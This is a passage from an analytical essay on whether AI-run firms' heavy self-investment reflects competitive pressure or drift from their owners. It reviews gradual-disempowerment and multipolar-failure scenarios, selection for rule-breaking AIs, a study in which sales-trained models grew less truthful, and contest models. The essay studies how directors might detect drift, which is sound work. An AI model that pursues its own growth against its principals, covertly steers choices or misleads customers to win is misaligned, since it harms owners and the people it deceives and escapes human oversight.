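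The company's statement that it is under pressure should not reassure them, since a drifted firm can say this as easily as a faithful one. The statement can even be slight evidence of drift. Take a thousand firms again, with 100 drifted, and suppose that half of each kind face heavy rivalry. About 95 drifted and 495 faithful firms show a high share, so drifted firms make up 16% of the high spenders. Of the 495 faithful firms, 90 are in markets without serious rivals. Suppose those 90 admit that they could spend less, and every other high spender says that competition forces it to spend so much. Drifted firms then make up 95 of the 500 that claim to be under pressure, or 19%. This assumes that faithful firms know how much pressure they are under, and GM's history suggests that some would not.

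A faithful firm could support its claim of competitive pressure by showing the directors what it expects to happen at 60% and at 80%, with the evidence for each forecast, and letting them choose. If the case for 80% were good, the firm would lose little by asking. A drifted firm would risk a refusal, which is much the same reason Jensen's managers preferred not to go back to investors.

Jensen's remedy for free cash flow was to bind managers to pay it out. A manager who promises higher dividends can cut them later, but a firm that borrows money and hands it to shareholders must repay its lenders or face bankruptcy court. The directors could apply the same principle by having surplus cash leave the company automatically, so that the AI systems had to request anything above an agreed level of self-investment. A faithful firm might object that waiting for approval would help its rivals or that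 its plans could leak, but it could still propose a limit that the directors could raise quickly.

Disclosure works only if the directors can judge what they receive. Jensen observed that the chief executive of a large company almost always decides what the board discusses and what information it gets. AI systems that wrote the forecasts would have the same advantage. In the trial mentioned earlier, people usually picked the option their AI agent covertly favoured. The directors would need figures from outside the firm, from sources such as customers, competitors or an independent auditor.

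### If the leader takes nearly everything

A sceptic can reply that in some markets even a very rich firm has no money to spare. If the company with the best AI ends up with almost all the customers, a firm with $10 billion in the bank cannot safely pay out any of it, because a rival might spend that much more and win. Suppose that winning the payroll market is worth $100 billion and losing is worth nothing. Spending another $1 billion is then worthwhile if it raises the company's chance of winning by more than one percentage point. If it raises the chance by only half a point, the expected gain is only $500 million, and the company would do better to pay out the $1 billion.

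So a large prize is not enough. More money must still buy a real advantage at the current level of spending, which it may not if the company is short of chips, data or ideas. GM, for example, outspent almost everyone and still lost much of its market. The race also has to be close, because a company far ahead can slow down and one far behind may have no realistic chance however much it spends. Finally, second place must be worth very little and the winner's lead must last. Otherwise, the runner-up could survive on a smaller group of customers or catch up next year, and so would have slack.

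Even if all of this is true, competition is an innocent explanation only if the principals want to race. Jensen's oil companies served their owners best by paying out cash and shrinking, which counts against the sceptic's assumption that a firm can no longer serve its principals once it loses its market. The payroll company's owners might prefer $1 billion now to a two-percentage-point higher chance of winning $100 billion, or they might want to sell the business to a competitor while it is still worth something. If the AI systems keep racing without asking the owners, pressure from rivals doesn't excuse that choice.

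## The view that the pressure is itself how human direction is lost

Suppose the payroll company's owners want to race, its AI systems are faithful, and its two competitors would take its customers if it spent less on its own AI. Then the competitive-pressure explanation is true. Some writers would still object to the 80%, because an innocent motive does not change what the money buys or who goes without it.

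Suppose the three companies are all faithful, and each spends $100 million a year and puts 80% of it into its own AI. If each put in 50% instead, none would gain on the others, and $90 million a year would be free for lower fees, dividends or whatever else people wanted. Some of that $90 million buys customers better payroll software, but the rest only keeps the three companies level with one another, and none of their principals would have chosen to spend it that way.

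### How firms come to need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People steer the economy partly on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and careful shopping, but mostly because firms need them as workers and customers. American consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Whatever its managers want, a firm has to offer work people will accept and products they will buy.

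AI could weaken both requirements. If it does most jobs more cheaply than people, wages shrink, households have less to spend, and firms earn more by selling to other firms. Strikes no longer cost employers much. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their new wealth to influence it. Firms that keep close human oversight make decisions more slowly than firms without it, so they fall behind.

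The payroll company would be affected by this early, because its business is paying human employees. A customer that replaces half its staff with AI needs half as much payroll service. A faithful company would look for other business, and might find that firms run by AI were the best customers. Its owners could still receive dividends, but fewer and fewer people would influence the company through their work or purchases.

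Firms have competed hard for a long time, and their customers have mostly gained from it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition served people because firms could win only by hiring and pleasing them. They expect AI to differ from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones. If AI can do the more complex tasks too, people have nowhere to move. This is a forecast, and the share of GDP that goes to pay does not support it so far, since it has stayed steady through a century of mechanisation.

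People could be fairly comfortable under what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which they stay rich through shares or public transfers while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks prosperous.

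### A board that stops asking

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how competition between automated companies might end. In his story, software firms sell an assistant that studies a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do their jobs, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court, and even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or only keep them content. Eventually the companies exhaust or destroy farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need but machines do not.

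Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, governments require the companies to report what they spend and how it will benefit society, which is roughly the information an overseer of the self-investment share would want. The requirement does not help, because some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and the stricter countries either follow them or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even if the leader changes or someone briefly wanders off. He concludes that making one company's AI loyal may not be enough, and that changing the pressure on all the companies could be easier.

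The story is an imperfect example of faithful firms drifting under pressure. The companies' true objectives are opaque sets of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices, so the companies may have been drifting from the start. A faithful company would also have warned its board long before the water ran out.

But a board can lose control of a faithful company that warns it. Suppose the payroll company's directors approve every large project, which takes three weeks, and a competitor's directors stop doing so. To keep up, the payroll company's directors start approving only the yearly budget, and later only a target for market share. Each time, the AI systems warn that they will have to guess more about what the directors want, and the directors accept this because they would otherwise lose customers. The systems still follow every instruction, but they now receive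 very few. Each of the three boards might have preferred to keep approving projects if the other two had done the same. The company's self-investment share could be 80% both before and after this change, so the directors could not tell from it how much control they had given up.

### Whether markets breed disloyal AI

Competition might also turn faithful firms into drifted ones. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection because they differ from one another, new versions resemble older ones, and some versions spread faster than others. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI can do everything the first can and has a few more options. It will therefore tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it.

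Even a small advantage in being copied can make one kind of AI system the majority if the copying continues for long enough. Suppose that 10% of AI systems would break a rule whenever they could get away with it, and that these systems spread 5% faster than the rest at each replacement. After 45 replacements they make up half of all systems, and after 90 they make up about 90%. Ninety replacements take 90 years if companies replace their systems once a year, but only about three months if AI systems revise one another every day. Unlike the market selection among firms that Alchian described, this selection can happen inside a firm that is never close to bankruptcy.

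In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that the three conditions are only a minimum. Evolution by natural selection works best when variation is blind, changes are small and each lineage inherits only from its own ancestors. AI developers plan their changes, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and borrow ideas freely from competitors. Boudry and Friederich think AI development resembles dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves. Breeders can select for obedience, and so can companies whose customers want obedient AI, even when competition is intense. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

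The scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have objected that developers select AI for intelligence, which might affect how easy it is to control, whereas farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which do not. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. He also points out that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code, people set the coding tests that determine which versions survive.

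Unlike chess programs, the systems in an AI-run firm would choose their successors. If the payroll company's directors test each new model for obedience before it takes over, they are the breeders, and Boudry's reassurance applies. If the systems choose the next model by how many customers it wins, selection depends on market success instead of the directors' preferences. However, humans need not be the ones with foresight, since faithful systems that understood the problem could select for faithfulness themselves.

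Selection between firms is also weaker when there are few competitors. With only three payroll companies, there are few alternatives to select from, and one of them may fail through bad luck or a lost lawsuit. A single company could still test thousands of versions of its AI in a year. So in a concentrated market, drift through selection would have to come mainly from how each firm picks its own models, which its principals can control. Hendrycks himself accepts that enough coordination between competitors could stop the process.

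### Two language models that learned to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether rewarding AI for commercial success makes it less honest. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them.

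El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They compared the trained models with the originals on new material, and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content. These are some results for the second version.

| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Win rate above 50% against the original, in points | Share of messages flagged before training | Share flagged after training |
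| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour became more common in both models. Of the ten combinations of model and problem, only Llama's social media posts improved. The models became less truthful despite instructions to stay truthful.

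The rise in falsehoods sounds larger in relative terms. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose 189%, but more than 95% of its posts still contained none. The paper's abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself, regardless of what the audience preferred.

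Training brought a commercial gain, at least for Llama's sales pitches. Human participants preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases. So an AI system can learn to mislead customers slightly more often because doing so wins slightly more often, even if nobody wants it to. This gives Hendrycks some support, on a small scale. Neither model controlled a budget, so the experiment cannot show whether competition would also teach an AI system to value its own growth.

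### Why every firm may automate too much

Competition can also hurt the owners of the competing firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market in which several identical firms each decide how many jobs to give to AI. A firm saves money on every job it automates. But the workers it lays off were also customers, and all the firms in the market share the sales lost when those workers spend less.

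Suppose there are three firms, a worker costs $100, and AI does the same job for $30, so automating a job saves $70. A laid-off worker replaces 30% of the lost income from other sources and would have spent half of the other 70% in this market, so the market loses $35 in sales. Each firm bears a third of that loss, or about $12. Suppose also that automating the next job costs an extra $1 for every percentage point of jobs already automated. A firm acting alone automates until this extra cost reaches $58, which is the $70 saving minus its $12 share of the lost sales, and so automates 58% of its jobs. If the three firms decided together, they would subtract the whole $35 and stop at 35%.

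In general, if *s* is the saving per job, *ℓ* the spending lost to the market, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which automation gets harder, then:

share each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

share that would be best for all the firms together = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

Both formulas apply as long as the answer is between 0 and 100%. The same figures give the following gains in profit from automation for each job a firm started with.

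| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Gain in profit per job, compared with no automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, or several that decide together | 35% | $6.13 |
| Three | 58% | $3.40 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them, and in this example their owners gain nothing from it. Every firm can foresee this, but a firm that held back alone would still lose the spending of workers its rivals laid off, and would miss the savings from automating. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would do better by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits would leave the firms' choices unchanged. In their basic model, only a tax on each automated job fully corrects the problem. In the three-firm example, the tax would be about $23, the part of the $35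 that a firm does not bear itself.

The model covers one market and one period, and its basic form assumes that owners spend nothing on what the firms sell. If laid-off workers soon found better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. The paper presents its finding as a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

The model also covers only the replacement of workers, which is just one reason to invest in AI. When the payroll company improves its software, it may take customers from its competitors, which pushes all three companies towards spending too much. But the competitors may also copy the improvement, which weakens the incentive to pay for it, and economists disagree about which effect is stronger in AI development. So the model explains why faithful firms might all spend more than their owners would like, but it does not show that an 80% self-investment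 share is too high.

### When an agreement would help

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that discussions of competition often treat as one. The first is rivalry that leaves everybody worse off, as in an arms race or the layoff model. Everyone involved would prefer to stop, so the remedy is an agreement they can all trust. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, partly because better technology may make such agreements easier to keep.

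The other problem arises when some values, such as a refusal to lie, are themselves a competitive handicap. Carlsmith's extreme case is a locust, like Shulman's, that gains speed by consuming whatever it reaches. An agent faithful to its values could not copy the locust without destroying what it cared about. An agreement not to race will not help, because the locust likes racing.

If all three payroll companies are faithful and their owners would prefer to spend 50%, a binding limit would suit everyone. If one of them has drifted and wants growth for its own sake, it will refuse the limit or try to evade it, and somebody will have to force it to comply. Carlsmith worries that giving anyone that much power could lead to tyranny or stagnation on the scale of a civilisation. He also mentions the vices of guilds and monopolies, which are the more likely danger in a market for payroll software,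 because a cap on AI spending could help three established companies keep out a fourth.

Carlsmith also thinks people will not necessarily lose control once firms stop needing their work. He expects human workers to eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, but human values could still direct the AI systems that replace them, as parents' care for their children directs the work of a security guard they hire. For the payroll company, this depends on whether the owners and directors can still make decisions that the systems have to follow.

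*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a legal form for AI-run corporations with human owners, argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that an owner will not readily let an AI spend the corporation's assets on its own whims. This reluctance protects well against drift but less well against competitive pressure, because an owner who fears losing the market will willingly approve spending 80% on self-improvement.

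*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is more doubtful about the law. It argues that as AI systems depend less on people, they gain less from trading with them, so trade gives them less reason to respect people's interests. The paper accepts that laws would protect people if they still bound AI after people had lost their leverage. The payroll company's directors still have leverage for now, since governments can tax and regulate such companies, and the sensible time to set terms is before the companies can do without people.

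### What the share would then measure

If all three payroll companies are faithful and all three spend 80%, the figure cannot help the directors judge their own company's loyalty. A regulator who saw all three sets of accounts could learn something about the market from it, but only by comparing it with the share that each company's principals would choose if the other two had to choose the same. If that share is 50%, rivalry accounts for the other 30 percentage points, which is the part of the budget the principals have lost control of. Without the comparison, the regulator could mistake good investment opportunities for pressure, because a company with no rivals might also put 50% into AI if its owners expected a good return.

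Pressure could also raise the directors' starting estimate of drift above the 10% used so far. Suppose Hendrycks is partly right, and heavy rivalry doubles the proportion of firms that drift, from 10% to 20%. The likelihood ratio of a high share in such a market is still only about 1.06, so seeing a high share raises the estimate from 20% to about 21%. Nearly all of the increase from 10% comes from the state of the market, so the directors should adjust their estimate for the market before they look at the accounts.

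## How much spending a race forces: models and the record of human industries

So far, we have guessed that the probability of a faithful firm spending a high share on self-improvement is 0.2 without serious rivals and 0.9 with them. Economists can improve on these guesses by working out what a firm that only wants to win a race should spend on it, and by examining what human-run firms spent on research when they had rivals. AI ran none of those firms, but the arithmetic is the same for anyone who weighs a prize against its cost.

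### The simplest contest

Suppose two payroll companies compete for a market that is worth $100 million to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each chooses how much to spend on its AI and cannot get the money back. Its chance of winning is its share of their combined spending. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) surveys the large body of theory that economists have built on rules like this one.

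If a company spends *x*, its rivals together spend *R*, and the prize is worth *V*, then:

expected profit = *Vx*/(*x* + *R*) − *x*

One more dollar raises the company's chance of winning by *R*/(*x* + *R*)². The company should keep spending until *V* times that amount has fallen to one dollar. With *n* equal companies, *R* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives:

spending by each company = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

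Two companies therefore spend $25 million each. If one of them spent $26 million instead, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. That increase is worth $0.98 million, slightly less than the extra $1 million it costs. The table gives the results for other numbers of companies. The self-investment shares assume that each company has a total budget of $50 million.

| Companies | Spending on AI by each | Spending by all together | Self-investment share | Expected profit of each |
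| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $25.0m | $50.0m | 50% | $25.0m |
| 3 | $22.2m | $66.7m | 44% | $11.1m |
| 4 | $18.8m | $75.0m | 38% | $6.3m |
| 10 | $9.0m | $90.0m | 18% | $1.0m |

In this contest, more rivals raise total spending but lower what each company spends. A payroll company could not explain a high share spent on self-improvement by pointing to many competitors, because it would spend the most against a single equal rival.

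Holding back also costs a company little. If it spends $15 million against a rival's $25 million, it wins 37.5% of the time and expects a profit of $22.5 million, only $2.5 million less than if it had matched the rival. A firm faithful to its owners might well choose the lower figure if they cared about something else that the $10 million could buy.

Both results depend on the assumption that a small advantage in spending improves the odds only a little. If the odds depended on the square of spending, two equal companies would spend $50 million each and use up the whole prize. Mistakes can also raise spending. Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, studies firms that overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome in the family of contests to which this example belongs. Overconfidence that is low relative to the number of competitors raises spending, and the total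 can exceed the value of the prize. Above a certain level, more overconfidence lowers spending. A faithful firm that was a little too sure of its research ideas could therefore overspend without seeking its own growth.

### If a drifted firm wants the prize more

Suppose a faithful firm values the market at $100 million, as its owners do, while a drifted firm values it at $200 million because it also wants the power that comes with winning. (The arithmetic is the same if the drifted firm values the market at $100 million but treats each dollar of its owners' money as costing 50 cents.) With two competitors, each spends in proportion to how much it values winning. A drifted firm facing a faithful rival spends $44.4 million, and the rival spends $22.2 million. Two faithful firms would each spend $25 million.

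The faithful rival cuts its spending slightly when it faces a drifted firm, because its chance of winning has fallen to a third. The sceptic's argument that one drifted firm can raise spending throughout a market therefore holds if falling behind is fatal, but not in a contest like this one.

How clearly the share separates the two kinds of firm depends on the size of their budgets:

| Total budget | Share if the firm is faithful | Share if the firm has drifted |
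| --- | --- | --- |
| $100m | 25% | 44% |
| $50m | 50% | 89% |
| $30m | 83% | 100% |
| $20m | 100% | 100% |

If each firm has a budget of $50 million, directors who know the value of the prize can easily tell a drifted firm from a faithful one by the share of its budget it spends. If each has $20 million, both would like to spend more than they have, so both spend everything and the share doesn't distinguish them. The share also doesn't distinguish them if both value winning at $100 million, whatever their budgets. That could happen if the drifted firm wanted only the market's profits, or if the faithful firm's owners had their own reasons to want a dominant position.

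A tight budget is therefore a better excuse than fierce competition. But a faithful firm with $20 million and a good chance at $100 million can make a strong case to lenders or new shareholders. If it could raise more money and did not try, the directors might ask why its budget was still so small.

### Races that take time

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modelled a race in which every firm makes one payment at the start. A larger payment gives a firm a better chance of making the discovery at any later moment, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole reward. If the chance is proportional to the payment and firms value a late reward as much as an early one, the model reduces to the simple contest, and each firm pays less as the number of rivals rises.

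Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, found that this last conclusion depends on how firms pay for research. If firms pay year by year and stop when one of them wins, each spends faster when it has more rivals. More rivals bring the end of the race closer, so a firm that raises its yearly budget expects to pay the higher rate for a shorter time.

An example shows the difference. The prize is still $100 million, and a company spending *x* million dollars a year makes the winning discovery at a rate of 0.15√*x* per year. Spending $25 million a year buys a rate of 0.75, or one discovery every 16 months on average. The single payments in the table come from the simple contest.

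| Companies | Single payment by each | Yearly spending by each | Average total that each pays before somebody wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $25.0m | $25.0m | $16.7m |
| 3 | $22.2m | $36.0m | $13.3m |
| 4 | $18.8m | $41.3m | $10.7m |

A payroll company that rents computing power by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's assumption than to Loury's. Its directors, who read yearly accounts, would see the rate of spending rise from $25 million to $41 million as rivals entered, even though the company would expect to spend less in total. On this model, competition from several rivals is a plausible explanation for a high self-improvement share in any one year.

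Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, also in 1980, considered a race in which whoever spends most is certain to finish first. Only one firm does the research. But if others are free to enter, that firm has to spend so much that nobody could profit from overtaking it, and this spending uses up the full value of the prize. An overseer who counted active competitors would find none and might wrongly conclude that the firm could spend less without losing its lead.

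### When one firm is ahead

The models so far assume that all competitors start level. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, shows how even a small lead can end a race. If the firms can watch each other's progress, the follower realises that the leader can always speed up enough to beat it, so it drops out, and the leader slows to the pace of a firm with no rivals. The race continues if the follower has some way to jump ahead, such as a breakthrough that the leader does not notice in time.

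Christopher Harris and John Vickers added more chance to the race in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, the leader usually works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows. The simple contest gives similar results if it has more than one round. Suppose a payroll company needs one more breakthrough to win the $100 million and its rival needs two, with a separate contest for each breakthrough. If the rival wins the next one, the two are level, and each can expect a profit of $25 million from the final round. The leader therefore has $75 million at stake in the next round, and the rival has $25 million. The leader spends $14.1 million on that round and the rival $4.7 million, compared with $25 million each when they are level.

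With a budget of $50 million, the leader's share would be 28%. If the payroll company were this far ahead with a share of 50%, a close race could not explain that share.

A drifted leader that valued the market at $200 million might spend even less. If the rival knew the leader had drifted, it would expect to gain little by catching up and would spend only $0.9 million, so the leader would need to spend $9.2 million, or 18% of its budget. If the rival thought the leader was faithful and still spent $4.7 million, the drifted leader would spend about $19 million, or 37%. The share of its budget that a leading company spends on self-improvement could therefore mislead the directors in either direction. These figures assume that the drifted firm wants better AI only to win the market, and one that wanted greater ability for its own sake would have no reason to slow down.

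### Drug firms that did not follow their rivals

Economics textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies chasing the same molecule. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested this account using confidential data on individual research programmes at ten drug companies, five American and five European, over more than 17 years. Together, the companies did about a quarter of the world's drug research. Cockburn describes the work in a chapter of *Risk and Return* (1999), published by OHE, a British health economics institute.

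If drug companies race, each should spend more on a given type of drug when its rivals do, but their spending may also move together because they have all read the same scientific news. To allow for this, Cockburn and Henderson looked for events that might start a race, for instance by tracking the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year. After they controlled for these events, a company's spending had no reliable connection with its rivals' spending. Year-to-year changes in spending were not correlated either. The best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before.

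Companies in a race also seem to learn from their rivals' successes. Cockburn and Henderson counted important patents per research dollar and found that a company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive. We would expect the opposite if each company's discoveries simply left fewer for the others to make.

The findings count against the payroll company's argument that it must spend 80% because its two competitors do. In OHE's volume, Cockburn attributes them to drug research offering many prizes rather than a single winner-take-all prize. A dozen high blood pressure drugs of the same type can all sell, because patients respond to them differently.

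But the study does not show that drug companies were free to spend less. In the simple contest, two companies spend $25 million each. If one raises its spending to $36 million or cuts it to $16 million, the other does best by spending $24 million. Each company spends this money only because it has a rival, yet a researcher who checked whether their spending moved together would find almost no sign of it. Cockburn and Henderson conclude that the most wasteful kinds of race describe the industry poorly, but they do not rule out strategic behaviour.

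The data also cover only the search for new drugs, and companies may behave differently in clinical trials. *Strategic Research and Development Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2020) estimates that faster approval and longer protection from competitors could draw more companies into Phase 3, the last large trials before approval, even though they would face stronger competition there. This fits the contest models, in which a larger prize attracts more spending.

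### British firms that were level and firms that were behind

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using patents from 311 listed firms. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They judged competition by profit margins, reasoning that firms with strong competitors cannot charge much more than their costs.

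Aghion and colleagues found that innovation followed an inverted U as competition increased. It was highest in industries where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales, which was close to the typical margin. Their fitted curve implies about 36% fewer weighted patents at margins of 10% than at the peak, and about 20% fewer at margins of 2%. Successful inventors can weaken competition by beating their rivals, so the researchers also used changes in competition that came from outside, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and found that the curve had the same shape.

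One explanation is that the effect of competition on a firm's efforts to improve its technology depends on whether the firm is level with its rival or behind. Suppose a firm with better technology than its rival earns $10 million. If two firms with equal technology compete gently, they earn $5 million each, so either would gain $5 million by pulling ahead. If fierce competition drives their profits to zero, pulling ahead is worth the full $10 million, and both try harder. The effect is the reverse for a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing. Catching up brings it $5 million when competition between level firms is gentle, but nothing immediately when it is fierce.

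This supports the competitive-pressure explanation for a company that is level with its rivals, and weakens it for one that is behind. Fierce competition also tends to separate firms that start out level. In the British data, more competitive industries had wider productivity gaps between the best firm and the rest, so the pressure on each firm could fade as the race went on.

But patents record results, not the effort that the self-investment share measures. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead, they found the same shape, though it was not statistically significant. Their sample was much smaller because few British firms had to report research spending before 1990. They also measured average innovation in each industry, which cannot show how much of its budget any one firm had to spend.

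### Intel with and without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied an industry much more like the payroll companies' market. Intel and AMD together sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers, and performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. Goettler and Gordon built a model in which both firms choose prices and research budgets while customers decide when to replace their computers. They fitted it to data from 1993 to 2004, then removed AMD from the model.

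| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research spending by the industry, per quarter | $830m | $1,672m |
| Chance that the best processor improves in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| Average price of a processor | $194 | $297 |

In the model, Intel without a rival spends about twice as much as Intel and AMD together spend when they compete. Processors do not wear out, so Intel competes mainly with the computers people already own and has to offer something better to make them buy again. Without AMD to hold down prices, it also earns more from each improvement. Customers would still lose about $12 billion a year, because the higher prices would outweigh the benefit of the extra innovation.

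Goettler and Gordon's result is strong evidence against treating a high research budget as proof of rivalry, at least in an industry where customers buy a product once and keep it. Payroll customers pay every month, so a payroll company cannot earn much from upgrades in the same way. Goettler and Gordon also found that two firms would have innovated more than one, reversing the result, if new customers had arrived fast enough or if buyers had cared much more about quality and less about price.

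Spending also depended on how much AMD could learn from Intel. In the model, a firm that is behind improves more cheaply because it can copy some of the leader's advances. When Goettler and Gordon removed this advantage and gave both firms Intel's strengths, the firms competed hard at first, then one fell far behind and gave up, and the leader slowed down. Industry spending averaged only $486 million a quarter. The payroll company might therefore face lasting pressure only if its competitors could keep learning from one another.

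On average, Intel spent 11% of its revenue on research and AMD spent 20%. AMD's percentage was higher because it was a much smaller company; in dollars, it spent about a quarter as much as Intel. So a payroll company that spent a higher percentage than its rival would not necessarily be more ambitious.

### Hard disk makers that waited too long

The hard disk industry comes closest to supporting the claim that a firm must invest or disappear. Igami (2017), *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied its move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks between 1981 and 1998. Across several such changes in disk size, only about half of the established firms made the new product, and those that did started about two years later than newcomers. Firms that never switched gradually disappeared along with demand for the old disks. The seven major firms left in Igami's data by 1998 all made 3.5-inch disks.

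Established firms had a reason to wait, because each new disk they sold might replace one of their own old ones. They also had a reason to hurry, since a firm that moved early could discourage others from entering. Igami estimated a model of the industry and switched off these incentives in turn. In a 2013 draft with detailed results, Igami measured how far the proportion of established firms making the new disks lagged behind that of newcomers:

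| Version of the model | Lag of established firms behind newcomers |
| --- | --- |
| Both incentives present | 10.3 percentage points |
| No fear of replacing their own sales | 5.3 points |
| No attempt to influence rivals | 16.5 points |

So rivalry did speed up the established firms' investment, but fear of losing their existing sales held them back almost as strongly. Igami attributes at least 57% of the lag to that fear in the published version, compared with 51% in the draft. The pressure also varied over time. In the draft's model, an established firm's chance of switching in a given year rose to 37% in 1988 and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new disks, and one more could not expect to recover its costs.

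A payroll company that pointed to this history would be right that a firm can fail by investing too little. But the firms that waited were human-run businesses with profitable products to protect, and many of them judged that waiting served them best. A faithful firm in the same position might also spend a low share on self-improvement for years. An overseer who looked only at the surviving firms would miss the ones that waited and overestimate how often a faithful firm invests heavily.

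Igami's *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* extends the history to 2016, by which time the number of disk makers had fallen from a dozen to three. Innovation in that industry appears to rise with competition and then plateau, which suggests that the first few rivals matter most and further ones add little.

### What would make 80% necessary

None of these studies comes near to showing that rivals forced a firm to put most of its resources into improving its product. Intel and AMD were in one of the fastest technology races on record with 11% and 20% of revenue. (Research budgets leave out new factories, which a broader measure of self-investment might include.)

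An AI-run firm could spend a much higher share of its budget on self-improvement without being in a fiercer race. Suppose a payroll company spends $20 million a year on improving its AI and $80 million on everything else, so the share is 20%. If AI then takes over most of the other work and the $80 million falls to $5 million, the share rises to 80%, even though spending on the AI hasn't changed. A drifted firm and a faithful one could both save money this way, so the directors should look at the dollar amount as well as the percentage, and ask what happened to the $75 million saved.

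Suppose the payroll company spends $80 million of a $100 million budget on its AI. In the simple contest with two equal rivals, the market would have to be worth $360 million to each of the three companies to justify that spending. If the market were worth only $167 million to the owners, a drifted firm that valued it at twice that amount would also spend $80 million, but its two faithful rivals would spend only $27 million each.

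The systems told the board that both competitors spend as much as they do. If that is true, it is evidence against only this company having drifted, but not against all three having drifted, since three drifted firms would each spend $80 million on a market worth $180 million to their owners. Each company's owners would then expect to lose $20 million, because a one-in-three chance of $180 million is worth $60 million.

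If a payroll service needs at least the remaining $20 million to run, the calculation gives only a minimum value for the prize, because a faithful firm would spend the same $80 million on any prize above $360 million. Either way, the directors need an outside estimate of what winning is worth. A potential buyer could tell them what it would pay for the company now, and how much more it would pay if both rivals were gone.

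## What AI developers' markets and accounts show about forced spending

The companies that build the leading AI models resemble the payroll company more closely than makers of drugs, processors or hard disks do, because they also decide each year how much to spend on improving their AI. They are still only a proxy for an AI-run firm, because people set their budgets. Nobody has established that these companies are faithful to their principals either, so a high self-investment share does not show what a faithful firm would spend. They also sell AI itself, while the payroll company sells a service that AI helps it provide, so a better model should win customers more directly for an AI developer. If competition does not force developers to spend 80% on self-improvement, it probably does not force a payroll company to either.

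### How fast buyers leave an ageing model

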